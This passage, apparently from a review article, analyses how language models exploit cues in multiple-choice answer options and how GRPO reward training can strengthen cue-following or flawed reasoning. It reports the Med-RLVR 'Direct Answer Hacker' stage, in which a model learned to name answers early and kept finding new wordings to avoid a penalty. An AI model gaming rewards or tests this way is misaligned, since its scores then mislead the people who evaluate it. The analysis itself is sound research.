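| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice marks and the true marks disagreed, the model had chosen the right letter but couldn't produce the answer. Strict grading and vague questions are unlikely to explain this, because the problems are complete and a program can check the answers. Working backwards from the options might explain some of these cases.

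Outside mathematics, many questions, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", have no single answer without the options. Chandak and colleagues used a language model to filter the roughly 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, which left 5,500. Two annotators then examined 800 of these and agreed that 493 were specific enough and had only one correct answer. The filtering removed many questions in law, history and psychology, so the results mostly concern scientific and technical subjects.

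Good matching models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, both on these items and on a similar selection from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. Without the options, accuracy on the GPQA items fell by more than 20 points, and the best model scored about 60%. A fall from 80% to 60% on four-option items would give an *E* of 0.10, so correcting for blind guessing removes about half of the gap that remains after careful selection and grading.

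The rankings also changed. On MMLU-Pro, the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, trained on the larger R1 model's outputs, fell considerably, while GPT-4.1 Nano rose. If some models gain more from the options than others, a multiple-choice leaderboard can rank the wrong model first.

### Medical exams without the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 12 current models on 2,576 four-option questions from three medical benchmarks, with and without the options. Claude Sonnet 5 compared the answers given without options with the answer key. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 23 percentage points.

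The paper reports the raw losses. Putting its scores into Raman and colleagues' formula gives a different picture of which models depend on the options most:

| Model | With options | Without options | Loss in points | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 0.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 0.23 |
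| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 0.15 |
| Average of all 12 | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 | 0.19 |

Llama 3.1 8B lost almost 9 points more than GPT-5.6 Luna, but they have the same *E*. The weaker model guesses on more items, so it loses more when guessing stops working. Across all 12 models, blind guessing could account for about 12 of the 31 points.

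Some of the remaining 19 points probably come from questions that can't be answered without their options. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed PubMedQA, whose answers are always yes, no or maybe, but they don't describe filtering the other three benchmarks. One question they reproduce, "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", is impossible to complete without the options. It comes from MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, where the average loss was about 36 points. The average loss was 28–29 points on the other two benchmarks, which mostly describe a patient and ask about diagnosis or treatment.

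The grading seems sound by comparison. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. A sample of 25 can't rule out that a tenth of all rejections were wrong, but correcting that many would add only about 5 points to the average free-answer score.

The two MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine, had the largest losses. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options, but they tested only two medically trained models and didn't compare them with the general Gemma models that MedGemma was built from.

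The paper's token counts suggest another explanation for the losses, which is that some models apparently reasoned much less without the options. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens (pieces of words) per question with the options and about 180 without. These counts include the prompt, so 180 tokens leave little room for reasoning after a case description. Token use fell most, by a factor of 9 to 11, for the three models with the largest losses, the two MedGemmas and Qwen 3.5 9B. For the other nine, it fell by a factor of between 1 and 5. The counts are a rough guide, because the prompts differed and the multiple-choice figures include PubMedQA. The scores can't separate the effect of reduced reasoning from the effect of hiding the options.

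Nananukul and Kejriwal also asked the models to write the missing question from the options. Success rates ranged from 9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 27% for Qwen 3.7 Plus. They meant this to measure memorization, but a check of 120 successful attempts found little sign of it. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 rated 107 of the 120 as inferable from the options and ordinary medical textbook associations, and neither run found a detail that the model could only have remembered.

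### Exploitation or legitimate inference?

Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores exaggerate the ability of reasoning models, because those models exploit the options. Balepur and colleagues argue that using the options to succeed isn't always a flaw, since it often draws on recalled facts and on inference. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Raman and colleagues are concerned with how well a score predicts performance on open questions. Those rarely list possible answers, so for this purpose it doesn't matter whether a model used the length of an option or a fact about enzymes. That difference does matter to Balepur and colleagues, who ask whether the model used relevant knowledge, which is what separates partial knowledge from test-wiseness.

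The objections about grading and vague stems don't undermine the case for exploitation, at least in mathematics and the sciences, where Chandak and colleagues controlled for both. But the case shows only that the options help. Neither *E* nor the loss without options measures how much of that help comes from cues.

The case for legitimate inference depends heavily on models' written reasoning, mostly about items shown without their questions. Balepur and colleagues also examined some responses to complete items. Models still made shallow remarks, such as calling an answer a "textbook example", but usually after they had solved the problem. This suggests that the models didn't choose most of those answers because of cues.

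On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well without the question stems as with them when they answered directly. Most of their ordinary score could therefore have come from the options. When the models reasoned before answering, the gap between the two scores widened, so they made more use of the questions.

None of these studies isolates the effect of reward training. Raman and colleagues' reasoning models differ from the other models in their developers, training text and general ability, any of which could affect how well they use the options. Some of them, such as the small DeepSeek-R1 models, learned to reason by imitating a larger model's responses rather than through their own reward training. Balepur and colleagues compared the same model with and without written reasoning. This isolates the effect of the reasoning, but they varied the training only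 in a small GRPO experiment in their appendix.

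## Which behaviour does the reward strengthen?

Models already get substantial help from the answer options before any training on exam items. Whether training makes them rely on the options more depends on which way of answering earns the most reward. A simplified case with only two ways of answering shows the main result.

### Two competing routes

Suppose that in each rollout a model either works from the question, with probability *w*, or follows a cue in the options, with probability 1 − *w*. Working from the question gives the right letter with probability *a*, and following the cue gives it with probability *b*. If a right letter earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

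> R = wa + (1 − w)b = b + w(a − b)

Training changes the model's parameters, and *w* changes as a result. To represent this with a single parameter θ, let *w* be the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which climbs from 0 to 1 as θ increases. The slope of this function is w(1 − w), so the gradient of the expected reward (how fast it rises with θ) is

> dR/dθ = w(1 − w)(a − b)

Reinforcement learning moves θ in the direction that raises the reward. The model therefore learns to work from the question more often if *a* is larger than *b*, and to follow cues more often if *b* is larger. The factor w(1 − w) affects only the speed of this change. It is zero when the model never uses one of the routes, because an unused route can't earn a reward.

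Studies of mathematics training suggest that reinforcement learning works in large part by changing which of its existing ways of reasoning a model uses. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that training changed a model's choices at only a few points in its responses, where more than one line of reasoning was likely. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) compared models before and after training on arithmetic and harder mathematics. The trained models used the more successful reasoning patterns more often, while the success rate of each pattern sometimes hardly changed.

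Suppose that some exam items contain a cue and the rest are clean. The model's knowledge gives *a* = 0.45 on both kinds. A model looking for cues has to guess on a clean four-option item, so *b* = 0.25 there, while *b* = 0.55 on a cued item. The gap *a* − *b* is then +0.20 on clean items and −0.10 on cued ones. Each clean item therefore pushes the model toward working from the question twice as strongly as each cued item pushes it toward following cues, and the two effects cancel when two thirds of the items are cued. With a smaller share of cued items, the model learns to work from the question on every item, even on cued ones, where this lowers its accuracy by 10 percentage points; with a larger share, it learns to follow cues throughout.

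The balance point is lower for a model that knows less. If *a* is 0.30, the gaps are +0.05 and −0.25, and the balance point is one cued item in six. The BenchMarker audit flagged shortcuts in 12% of MMLU items and 31% of HellaSwag items. If those shortcuts worked as well as the cue in this example, the reward would favour cue use only for the weaker model, and only on HellaSwag.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can stop the better route from taking over completely. According to Chen and colleagues, in the ideal case, training with this penalty multiplies each route's starting probability by e^(success rate/penalty weight) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two routes start out equally common and one succeeds 5 percentage points more often, a penalty weight of 0.05 leaves the better route with 73% of the rollouts. A weight of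 0.001, which Chen and colleagues describe as typical, leaves it with practically all of them.

The calculation also treats *a* and *b* as fixed, although training can make a model better at either route. The expected reward rises by *w* times any small improvement in *a* and by 1 − *w* times any small improvement in *b*, so the same improvement adds more reward on the route the model already uses more often.

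### Learning where each route pays

A model that can recognise cued items can learn a separate *w* for each kind of item, which works better than choosing one route for all of them. The same gradient then applies within each kind, so the model learns to work from the question on clean items and to follow the cue on cued ones. With half the items cued, it ends up with 50% right instead of 45%. The balance point at two thirds disappears. Even if only a tenth of the items are cued, the model can learn to follow the cue on that tenth, though more slowly because it sees fewer of them.

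Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, observed this kind of sorting in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They invented a number system in which symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10, and set the model two kinds of problem. In the first, the model was given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result. In the second, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They first trained the model on worked solutions that used two methods, forward and backward reasoning. Either method can solve both kinds of problem, but forward reasoning suits the first kind and backward reasoning the second. After this training, the model chose between the methods at random.

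GRPO then rewarded only correct final answers. Within about 40 training steps the model had learned to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy on long problems eventually rose from 47% to 96%. When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, the model used forward reasoning about 90% of the time and backward reasoning for the rest. A model with a single *w* would have dropped backward reasoning.

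Copies that started with only one method never learned the other. The copy that started with only forward reasoning stayed at 11% on the long problems suited to backward reasoning. Reward training may therefore strengthen cue-following only in models that already tend to follow cues. Small models seem to have this tendency, judging by Zhao's test with longer distractors. The copy that started with only backward reasoning rose from 39% to 96% on the long problems suited to that method, so training can improve a method as well as select one.

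Exam cues are harder to sort than these problems, whose wording shows which kind they are. An exam item's text shows when one option is much longer than the others, but not whether that option is correct. The relevant *b* is therefore the success rate of choosing the long option across all items that have one, including those where it is wrong. If *b* is above *a*, the reward favours choosing the long option on such items.

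A model may also be able to tell when it knows little about a subject. Suppose choosing the long option is right 55% of the time, and working from the question is right 90% of the time on familiar subjects and 30% on unfamiliar ones. The reward would then strengthen the habit of choosing the long option only on unfamiliar subjects. This would be harder to detect than a general preference for long options, because the model would still answer from knowledge wherever it had enough.

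### Why lucky guesses mostly cancel out

Blind guessing is often rewarded on exam items, but those rewards don't push training in a consistent direction. Suppose a model knows nothing about an item and picks C. If C is right, the update makes that response more likely, but on the next item the right letter may be A. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters and nothing in the items predicts them, no letter gains on average.

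A recurring cue pushes training in the same direction each time it appears. Suppose rollouts that follow a cue are right 55% of the time, while the model's average is 45%. Then 100 such rollouts would earn about 10 more rewards than 100 average ones, give or take 5 from luck, and 10,000 would earn about 1,000 more, give or take 50. The surplus grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, while the variation from luck grows only with its square root.

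The argument depends on the model continually seeing new items. If the model trains on the same item many times, C is right every time, and the model can memorize the answer after a lucky guess. Reshuffling the options prevents it from memorizing the letter, but it can still memorize the text of the correct option.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar result for faulty marking. They assumed that the marking program sometimes misjudges whether a response is good or bad. The direction of training then depends on which kind of response is more likely to earn a reward. If good responses are, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. The team tested this by deliberately corrupting the rewards for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that wrote Python programs. Accuracy rose when good responses were more likely to be rewarded and fell when bad ones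 were.

Blind guessing on four-option items resembles a marking program that accepts a quarter of bad responses. If good reasoning always reaches the correct answer, the reward rates for good and bad responses differ by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so learning should be slower but still favour good reasoning. This result is less reassuring when items contain cues to the answer, because responses that exploit the cues are rewarded much more often than other bad responses. They can therefore become more common even while bad responses as a whole decline.

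Random rewards can still change a model a lot. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 on fixed responses to mathematics problems and assigned the rewards at random. Its accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs, but reached 80% in the best run. They argue that the prompts can draw out useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes strengthen. Noise may cancel out over many runs and still have a large effect on one, so a single training run is weak evidence about which behaviour the reward strengthens.

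### How GRPO weights right and wrong answers

When rewards are only 1 or 0, GRPO's advantages depend on nothing but how many rollouts in the group are right. For n₊ right and n₋ wrong rollouts, the formulas are

> advantage of each right rollout = √(n₋/n₊)
>
> advantage of each wrong rollout = −√(n₊/n₋)

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived the corresponding weights from the probability of success, and proved that GRPO raises this probability above the starting model's. For the grapefruit item, where four of eight rollouts were right, the advantages are +1 and −1. In groups of 16 they are:

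| Right rollouts | Advantage of each right rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout | Total for right rollouts | Total for wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +3.87 | −3.87 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +6.93 | −6.93 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +8.00 | −8.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +6.93 | −6.93 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +3.87 | −3.87 |

A rare success gets the largest individual advantage, but the advantages of a group's successes and failures always sum to zero. Rescaling by the spread of the group's rewards also gives some items more weight than others. In the two-route example, when both routes are equally common, this moves the balance point only from 67% to about 68% cued items.

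The format has a larger effect on items that are too hard for the model. If all 16 rollouts fail an open question, the item produces no update. On a four-option item, 16 blind guesses include both right and wrong answers 99% of the time, so the item produces an update even though no rollout contained any relevant knowledge. Many such items add a lot of noise to training.

### Does GRPO encourage guessing?

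Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, argue that these large advantages mislead the model toward guessing. They suppose that a model reasons its way to the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise guesses among *k* options. The share of right answers that come from reasoning is then

> p / (p + (1 − p)/k)

If a model reasons its way to the right answer with probability *p* = 0.1 and otherwise guesses at random, reasoning produces only 31% of its right answers when there are four options, and 53% when there are ten. All right rollouts in a group get the same advantage, so with four options 69% of the positive credit goes to lucky guesses. If only one rollout in a group of 16 is right, it gets an advantage of 3.87 even though it is probably a guess, since blind guessing alone would produce four right answers on average.

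Wang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to an untrained Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. They estimated that guesses made up 53% of its right answers on AQuA, a five-option mathematics test, and 30% on MMLU's mathematics items. Guessing can also succeed on open questions, since 56% of the problems in MATH, a common training set, have short answers such as small whole numbers. But the team's figures imply that random answers of the right form would be correct only about 1.5% of the time, averaged over the whole set.

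The formula correctly describes where right answers come from, but it leaves out the wrong guesses in the same group. With *p* = 0.1 and four options, 32.5% of all rollouts are right on average. In a large group, each right rollout has an advantage of about +1.44 and each wrong one about −0.69. A guess is right only a quarter of the time, so its average advantage is

> 0.25 × 1.44 − 0.75 × 0.69 = −0.16

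A reasoned rollout averages +1.44. Guesses therefore receive most of the positive credit but even more of the penalty, so training makes them less common. In the group with a single success, if all 16 rollouts guessed, the +3.87 for the lucky guess cancels the −0.26 for each of the other 15. Training then reinforces whatever distinguished the lucky response from the rest, which is usually its letter or irrelevant wording but can also be a cue.

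The spurious advantage is therefore better evidence that multiple-choice rewards are noisy than that they teach blind guessing. The team's own mathematics experiments can't settle which is true, because the team trained its models, of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, on MATH, whose problems have no answer options. The team also shows two responses in which the smaller model, trained with GRPO, solved the problem but chose the wrong letter. In one, the model correctly found that the largest factor of 54,321 other than itself is 18,107, then chose B, which was 121. The team suggests that the model relied on a spurious cue to choose the letter. A failure to match the result to its letter would explain the mistake equally well, and a multiple-choice reward would have penalised that mistake.

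### When flawed reasoning pays

Guo and colleagues calculate how often spurious rewards occur by multiplying two probabilities: that a rollout's reasoning is flawed, and that flawed reasoning still leads to the key. They break down the second probability as

> b = (1 − λ)s + λ/k

Here λ is the weight of random guessing, *k* is the number of options, and *s* is how strongly the model prefers the key over the distractors for other reasons when its reasoning is flawed. Adding options lowers the guessing term, and stronger distractors lower *s*.

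Suppose λ = 0.5, so half the weight is on guessing. With four options and weak distractors that give *s* = 0.8, flawed reasoning succeeds 52.5% of the time. Going from four options to ten, with *s* unchanged, lowers this to 45%. Keeping four options but strengthening the distractors until *s* = 0.2 lowers it to 22.5%. These values are invented, but they show why adding weak options may help little. Consistent with this, Guo's team found that distractor quality affected training even with only two options, and measured fewer spurious rewards after improving the distractors.

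Like the exploitation measure *E*, *s* mixes partial knowledge with test-wiseness, since ruling out the kidneys and preferring long options can both raise it.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a condition under which GRPO favours sound reasoning. Let *p* now be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, *a* the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and *b* the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

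> sound reasoning: (1 − p)(a − b)/σ
>
> flawed reasoning: −p(a − b)/σ

If *a* exceeds *b*, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and flawed reasoning has a negative one. This is the two-route result with the routes defined by reasoning quality. Wen and colleagues argue that the condition usually holds because models learn strong logical habits from their earlier training text. They acknowledge that a model may also have biases that happen to produce right answers, and that training could reinforce those biases.

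The table applies their formula to a model that reasons soundly in 20% of rollouts and answers correctly in 90% of those. The values of *b* are illustrative.

| Type of question | *b* | *a* − *b* | Average advantage of sound reasoning | Average advantage of flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0.05 | 0.85 | +1.64 | −0.41 |
| Ten options, blind guessing | 0.10 | 0.80 | +1.46 | −0.36 |
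| Four options, blind guessing | 0.25 | 0.65 | +1.07 | −0.27 |
| Two options, blind guessing | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.65 | −0.16 |
| Four options, weak distractors | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.36 | −0.09 |
| Four options, nearly perfect cue | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.17 | +0.04 |

When a question has few options, guessing is right more often, so the gap in average reward between sound and flawed reasoning is smaller. Sound reasoning still earns more than blind guessing as long as it beats chance. Weak distractors can narrow the gap further, and a good enough cue to the answer makes flawed reasoning that relies on it earn more reward than sound reasoning.

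Wen's team expects the gap to widen during training, because sound reasoning becomes more reliable and accidental successes become rarer. That is plausible for open mathematics questions. On exam items with recurring cues, *b* could rise instead as the model gets better at finding them.

### More than two routes

Dividing responses into sound and flawed hides the competition among different kinds of flawed reasoning. Consider a model that knows little about a subject and uses three routes:

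| Route | Share of rollouts | Success rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works from the question | 5% | 60% | +0.32 |
| Follows a cue | 70% | 50% | +0.12 |
| Guesses blindly | 25% | 25% | −0.39 |

Sound reasoning (working from the question) meets Wen's condition, since it succeeds 60% of the time and the other two routes together succeed only 43% of the time. But following the cue also succeeds more often than the model's overall average of 44%, so its advantage is positive too. The model follows the cue 14 times as often as it works from the question, and the total push toward the cue is about five times as strong. If each route has its own parameter, the first updates reduce the share of rollouts that work from the question, even though that route succeeds most often.

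Chen and colleagues call this the entanglement stage. They prove that the best route eventually becomes dominant in a simplified setting with fixed success rates and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. This can take an extremely long time if the best route starts out rare, and training may stop before then. A model trained on a subject it barely knows could therefore become more test-wise even if knowledge would have earned more reward in the end.

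When two routes to an answer are equally successful, the reward does not favour the one that uses knowledge. On the grapefruit item, recalling the gut enzyme and choosing the longest option both lead to B almost every time. Rad and colleagues show that, among equally successful routes, the one most common at the start comes to dominate. The reward can favour one route over the other only on items where they lead to different letters, and in a badly written exam the cues are often right.

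Flawed reasoning also persists in mathematics training, where lucky answers are rarer. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check the reasoning behind correct answers from three models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The checker judged 20–40% of the correct responses to be flawed, for example because of guessing or skipped steps. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose but the flawed share of its correct responses stayed at about 30%. Correct answers with flawed reasoning must therefore have become a larger share of all its responses.

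Wen's team found a more encouraging trend in a 32-billion-parameter model, where the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily during training. Both teams used language models to judge the reasoning, so differences between the judges may partly explain the different results. Even in the larger model, many responses to easy questions still contained flawed reasoning after nearly all the answers were correct. GRPO can do little to correct that reasoning at that point, because a question that every rollout answers correctly no longer changes the model. A model that always answers the grapefruit item correctly by choosing the longest option also stops learning from that item, even if it doesn't know about the enzyme.

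## What happened when models were trained on multiple-choice rewards?

The two-route calculation shows that the reward strengthens whichever way of answering earns more, but only experiments can show which way earns more on real exam items. Several teams have trained models on such items since early 2025, and scores on other multiple-choice exams usually rose. Few teams then tested the models with the question or the options hidden, so the reasons for the gains mostly have to be inferred from other results. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and those in the most controlled experiments had 3 to 14 billion.

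### Gains on other exams

Zhang and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter Med-RLVR model by rewarding its correct answers to 10,178 items from the US medical licensing exam, going through the items ten times. They trained a second copy by supervised learning, which showed it the correct letter for each item. The two copies scored about the same on new items from that exam, but the rewarded copy scored about 8 points higher on the 818 health items in MMLU-Pro.

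Zhang and colleagues suggest that the supervised copy had relied on spurious correlations, while the rewarded copy had learned to reason. But they had trained the supervised copy only to name a letter, so the 8-point difference combines the effect of the reward with the effect of writing out reasoning before answering. Both exams were also multiple-choice, so a habit such as preferring the longest option could carry over from one to the other.

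Larger models improved too. In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two versions of AlphaMed from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The 19,178 training items came from the US licensing exam (MedQA) and Indian entrance exams (MedMCQA). A response earned 1 if it ended with the right letter in a box and 0 otherwise. Each of the 300 training steps used 64 items, so the models saw each item about once and had little chance to memorize the answers.

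| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7% | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.5% |
| MedMCQA | 56.2% | 64.5% | 72.5% | 75.1% |
| PubMedQA | 75.2% | 80.4% | 78.5% | 80.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical items | 58.7% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 79.6% |
| GPQA, medical items | 42.7% | 58.4% | 55.7% | 77.5% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0% | 22.1% | 21.3% | 32.6% |

Only the first two tests come from the same exams as the training items, so the models learned something that transfers. Part of what they learned may just be the habit of reasoning before answering. Liu and colleagues tested some other models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. On the GPQA items, the prompt alone raised an untrained Qwen2.5 7B from 43% to 53%. They appear to have tested the untrained Llama models only without the prompt. But the prompt added just 3 points on MedQA, so it probably doesn't explain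 most of the 17-point gain there.

Guo and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on MedQA's items with a similar algorithm, but its MedQA score rose only from 59% to 62%. Liu and colleagues had gained 15.5 points in a pilot run with just 1,200 of those items. The untrained scores were almost identical, so the difference must come from how the teams trained or prompted the model, but neither paper isolates the cause.

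The reward also added little to a 32-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on medical reasoning. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) first trained Qwen3 32B on more than 100,000 worked examples, then used GRPO on multiple-choice questions alone. The second stage raised its scores on three medical tests by 0.2 to 2.3 points and lowered its MedMCQA score from 72.3% to 71.9%. They attribute the drop to a conflict between detailed reasoning and quick recall, but a change that small could easily be due to chance.

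### Small, easy and off-topic training sets

AlphaMed's pilot runs suggest that much of its gain did not come from medical facts in the training items. Liu and colleagues trained three copies of the 8-billion-parameter model on 1,200 items each, one copy on MedQA, one on MedMCQA and one on PubMedQA. The copies averaged 59.0%, 57.4% and 55.7%, respectively, across the six tests in the table, compared with 50.8% for the untrained model. Twelve hundred items can cover only a small part of the material in those tests.

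The most surprising result is that the copy trained on PubMedQA improved on all six tests, including the licensing exam. A program had generated its training questions from research abstracts and set the answers (mostly yes or no) by looking for negations. During training, the reward rose quickly and levelled off after about 20 steps, as we would expect if the model had found the surface pattern behind the answers, although easy questions could have the same effect. But spotting negations would hardly help a model choose between five diagnoses, so the copy must have learned something more general, such as reasoning before answering or finishing with a clear answer.

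Another run used only items that the untrained model had answered correctly in all five attempts. Such items give GRPO little to learn from. Even so, the resulting model scored higher on MedXpertQA, the hardest test, than HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests may not reflect genuine reasoning.

Part of the early rise in reward may have come from the model learning to finish its responses and box its answers. The team rated the difficulty of the items using five attempts by the untrained model, which was asked to reason step by step and box its answer. The published ratings imply that about 41% of its attempts on the MedQA training items were correct, although it scored 59% on the MedQA test. The two sets should be about equally hard, so some attempts may have failed because the model left out the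 box or ran out of space.

Training on text-only questions can also improve a model's answers to questions about medical images. In *MedVLThinker*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts both text and images. Rewards on about 16,500 text-only exam questions raised its average score on six image tests from 53.5% to 54.9%. Rewards on a much larger set of image questions helped less, perhaps because GPT-3.5 had written those questions and some were poor. The text-only questions can't have taught the model to read scans, but they may have improved its medical reasoning or its way of handling a list of options. A gain of 1.4 points is too small to be strong evidence for either explanation.

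### Does the gain extend to open answers?

Med-RLVR and AlphaMed were tested only on questions with a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that medicine lacks well-established open-ended benchmarks.

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Nemotron-CrossThink*. They collected about 589,000 questions, roughly half multiple-choice and half open. They used GRPO to train separate copies of Qwen2.5 7B, each on a single source, and tested every copy on seven benchmarks, including two sets of mathematics problems without options (MATH-500 and AMC23).

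| Training questions | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | MATH-500 | AMC23 | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 45.0% | 25.4% | 48.3% | 40.0% | 44.8% |
| MMLU training items, multiple-choice | 69.8% | 38.5% | 27.7% | 22.0% | 5.0% | 34.8% |
| Exam items written by AI models, multiple-choice | 70.5% | 52.4% | 24.6% | 54.2% | 35.0% | 45.7% |
| NuminaMath, open mathematics | 72.9% | 52.1% | 27.0% | 76.2% | 55.0% | 53.1% |

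The copy trained on MMLU's items lost more than half of its MATH-500 score and nearly all of its AMC23 score. It also did worse on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests, so it didn't simply trade open-answer ability for test-taking skill. It may have learned to reason less, which would hurt most in mathematics. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole problem, because training on the AI-written items raised the MATH-500 score by 6 points.

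The NuminaMath row is more informative about test-wiseness because its problems have no options, so their rewards can't teach a model to use cues in options. Training on them still raised the MMLU-Pro score by 7 points, about as much as training on the AI-written exam items did. A model can therefore gain that much on a multiple-choice exam without becoming more test-wise, although MMLU-Pro contains a lot of mathematics and science, which helps a model trained on mathematics.

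Akter and colleagues also found that training on open questions alone gave an average score 1.21% higher than training on a mixture of open and multiple-choice questions. They made the open version by removing the options and dropping questions that made no sense without them, so the two versions didn't contain exactly the same questions.

In a similar comparison, Guo and colleagues trained one copy of each model on MedQA's original items and another on the same items without options, then tested both on five medical benchmarks, four of them multiple-choice. Both copies of Qwen2 7B averaged about 41%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the copy trained without options averaged 50.5% and the copy trained with them averaged 49.5%. If rewards on the original items had taught much test-taking skill, the copies trained with options should have done better on tests with options. They did not, though a real advantage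 of about a point could have gone unnoticed.

### Naming the answer before reasoning

Zhang and colleagues read Med-RLVR's responses throughout training and describe six stages:

| Stage | Typical response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reasons briefly but ignores the required layout |
| 2 | Uses the layout but becomes wordy |
| 3 | Uses the layout and reasons more concisely |
| 4 | Names the answer at the start of the reasoning block, then justifies it |
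| 5 | Goes through the options before the reasoning block, then puts little but the answer inside it |
| 6 | Reasons concisely inside the block again, but still games the reward on some items |

The researchers call the fourth stage "Direct Answer Hacker" and suspect that it is peculiar to multiple-choice items, because the options leave so few possible answers. They tried penalizing responses that revealed the answer early, but the model switched to other wordings that did the same. Penalizing wrong answers made the behaviour more common and slightly lowered accuracy. Similar patterns appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model.

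Zhang and colleagues treat early answers as reward hacking, but the model still needed the right letter to earn each point, so it wasn't tricking the scoring program. The reward never required reasoning before the answer, and the model stopped doing it. Two details of the set-up may have encouraged this. A short response has fewer chances to break the layout and lose a point. The algorithm also deducts a little for each word that the starting model would have been unlikely to write, and these deductions can add up over a long response.

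Giving the answer before the explanation doesn't show whether the model also became test-wise, because it doesn't reveal how the model chose the letter. One training item describes a pregnant woman with a simple bladder infection and offers five antibiotics. A doctor would probably pick nitrofurantoin at once and explain the choice afterwards. A model could also answer first, either by recognizing the right drug, which would be using knowledge, or by picking the longest drug name, which would be using a cue.

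Skipping the reasoning may still make models more susceptible to cues. The models that Zhao and colleagues misled with longer distractors all answered without writing out their reasoning. A model that has learned to answer immediately has no later step in which to reject an attractive option that doesn't fit the patient. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by giving their model items with misleading cues before and after the fourth stage.

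Reasoning that comes before the answer isn't necessarily sound either. In one third-stage response about a man with chest pain and asthma, the model writes that he needs clopidogrel and a beta-blocker. It then rejects propranolol, which is a beta-blocker, as "not the best choice for this patient". Asthma is the usual reason to avoid propranolol, but the response never mentions it. If the answer key listed clopidogrel, this response would have earned the full reward. Adly and colleagues noticed the same problem in their 32-billion-parameter model, which sometimes reached the right letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, but they didn't count how often.

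### Training and the choices-only test

Balepur and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether the reward teaches a model to answer from the options. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5 3B, one with GRPO and one with supervised learning on the correct answers. They tested both on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, first with complete items and then with only the options. Both copies beat chance in every case. The GRPO copy outperformed the supervised copy mainly on complete items, and had no large lead when the question was missing.

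If GRPO had mainly taught the model tricks with the answer options, its lead over supervised learning should have survived when the question was removed. It didn't, which suggests that the reward improved how the model used the question. But supervised learning can also teach option patterns very well, as it did when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on options alone. Both of Balepur's copies could have learned such patterns equally well, and ruling that out would require a comparison with the untrained model.

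The experiment is also small, covering one model with 3 billion parameters, and Balepur and colleagues call it preliminary. They don't say whether the copies were trained on complete items or on options alone, which affects what the copies' choices-only scores mean. A choices-only test misses tricks that need the stem, such as picking the option that repeats a word from it.

### Two options or ten

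Guo and colleagues varied the number of options per question. They took 9,417 ten-option items from MMLU-Pro and set aside 1,413 for testing. They made five training sets from the rest, with two, four, six, eight and ten options per question, by dropping distractors at random. The questions and correct answers stayed the same. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B and a copy of Qwen2 7B on each set and tested every copy with every number of options.

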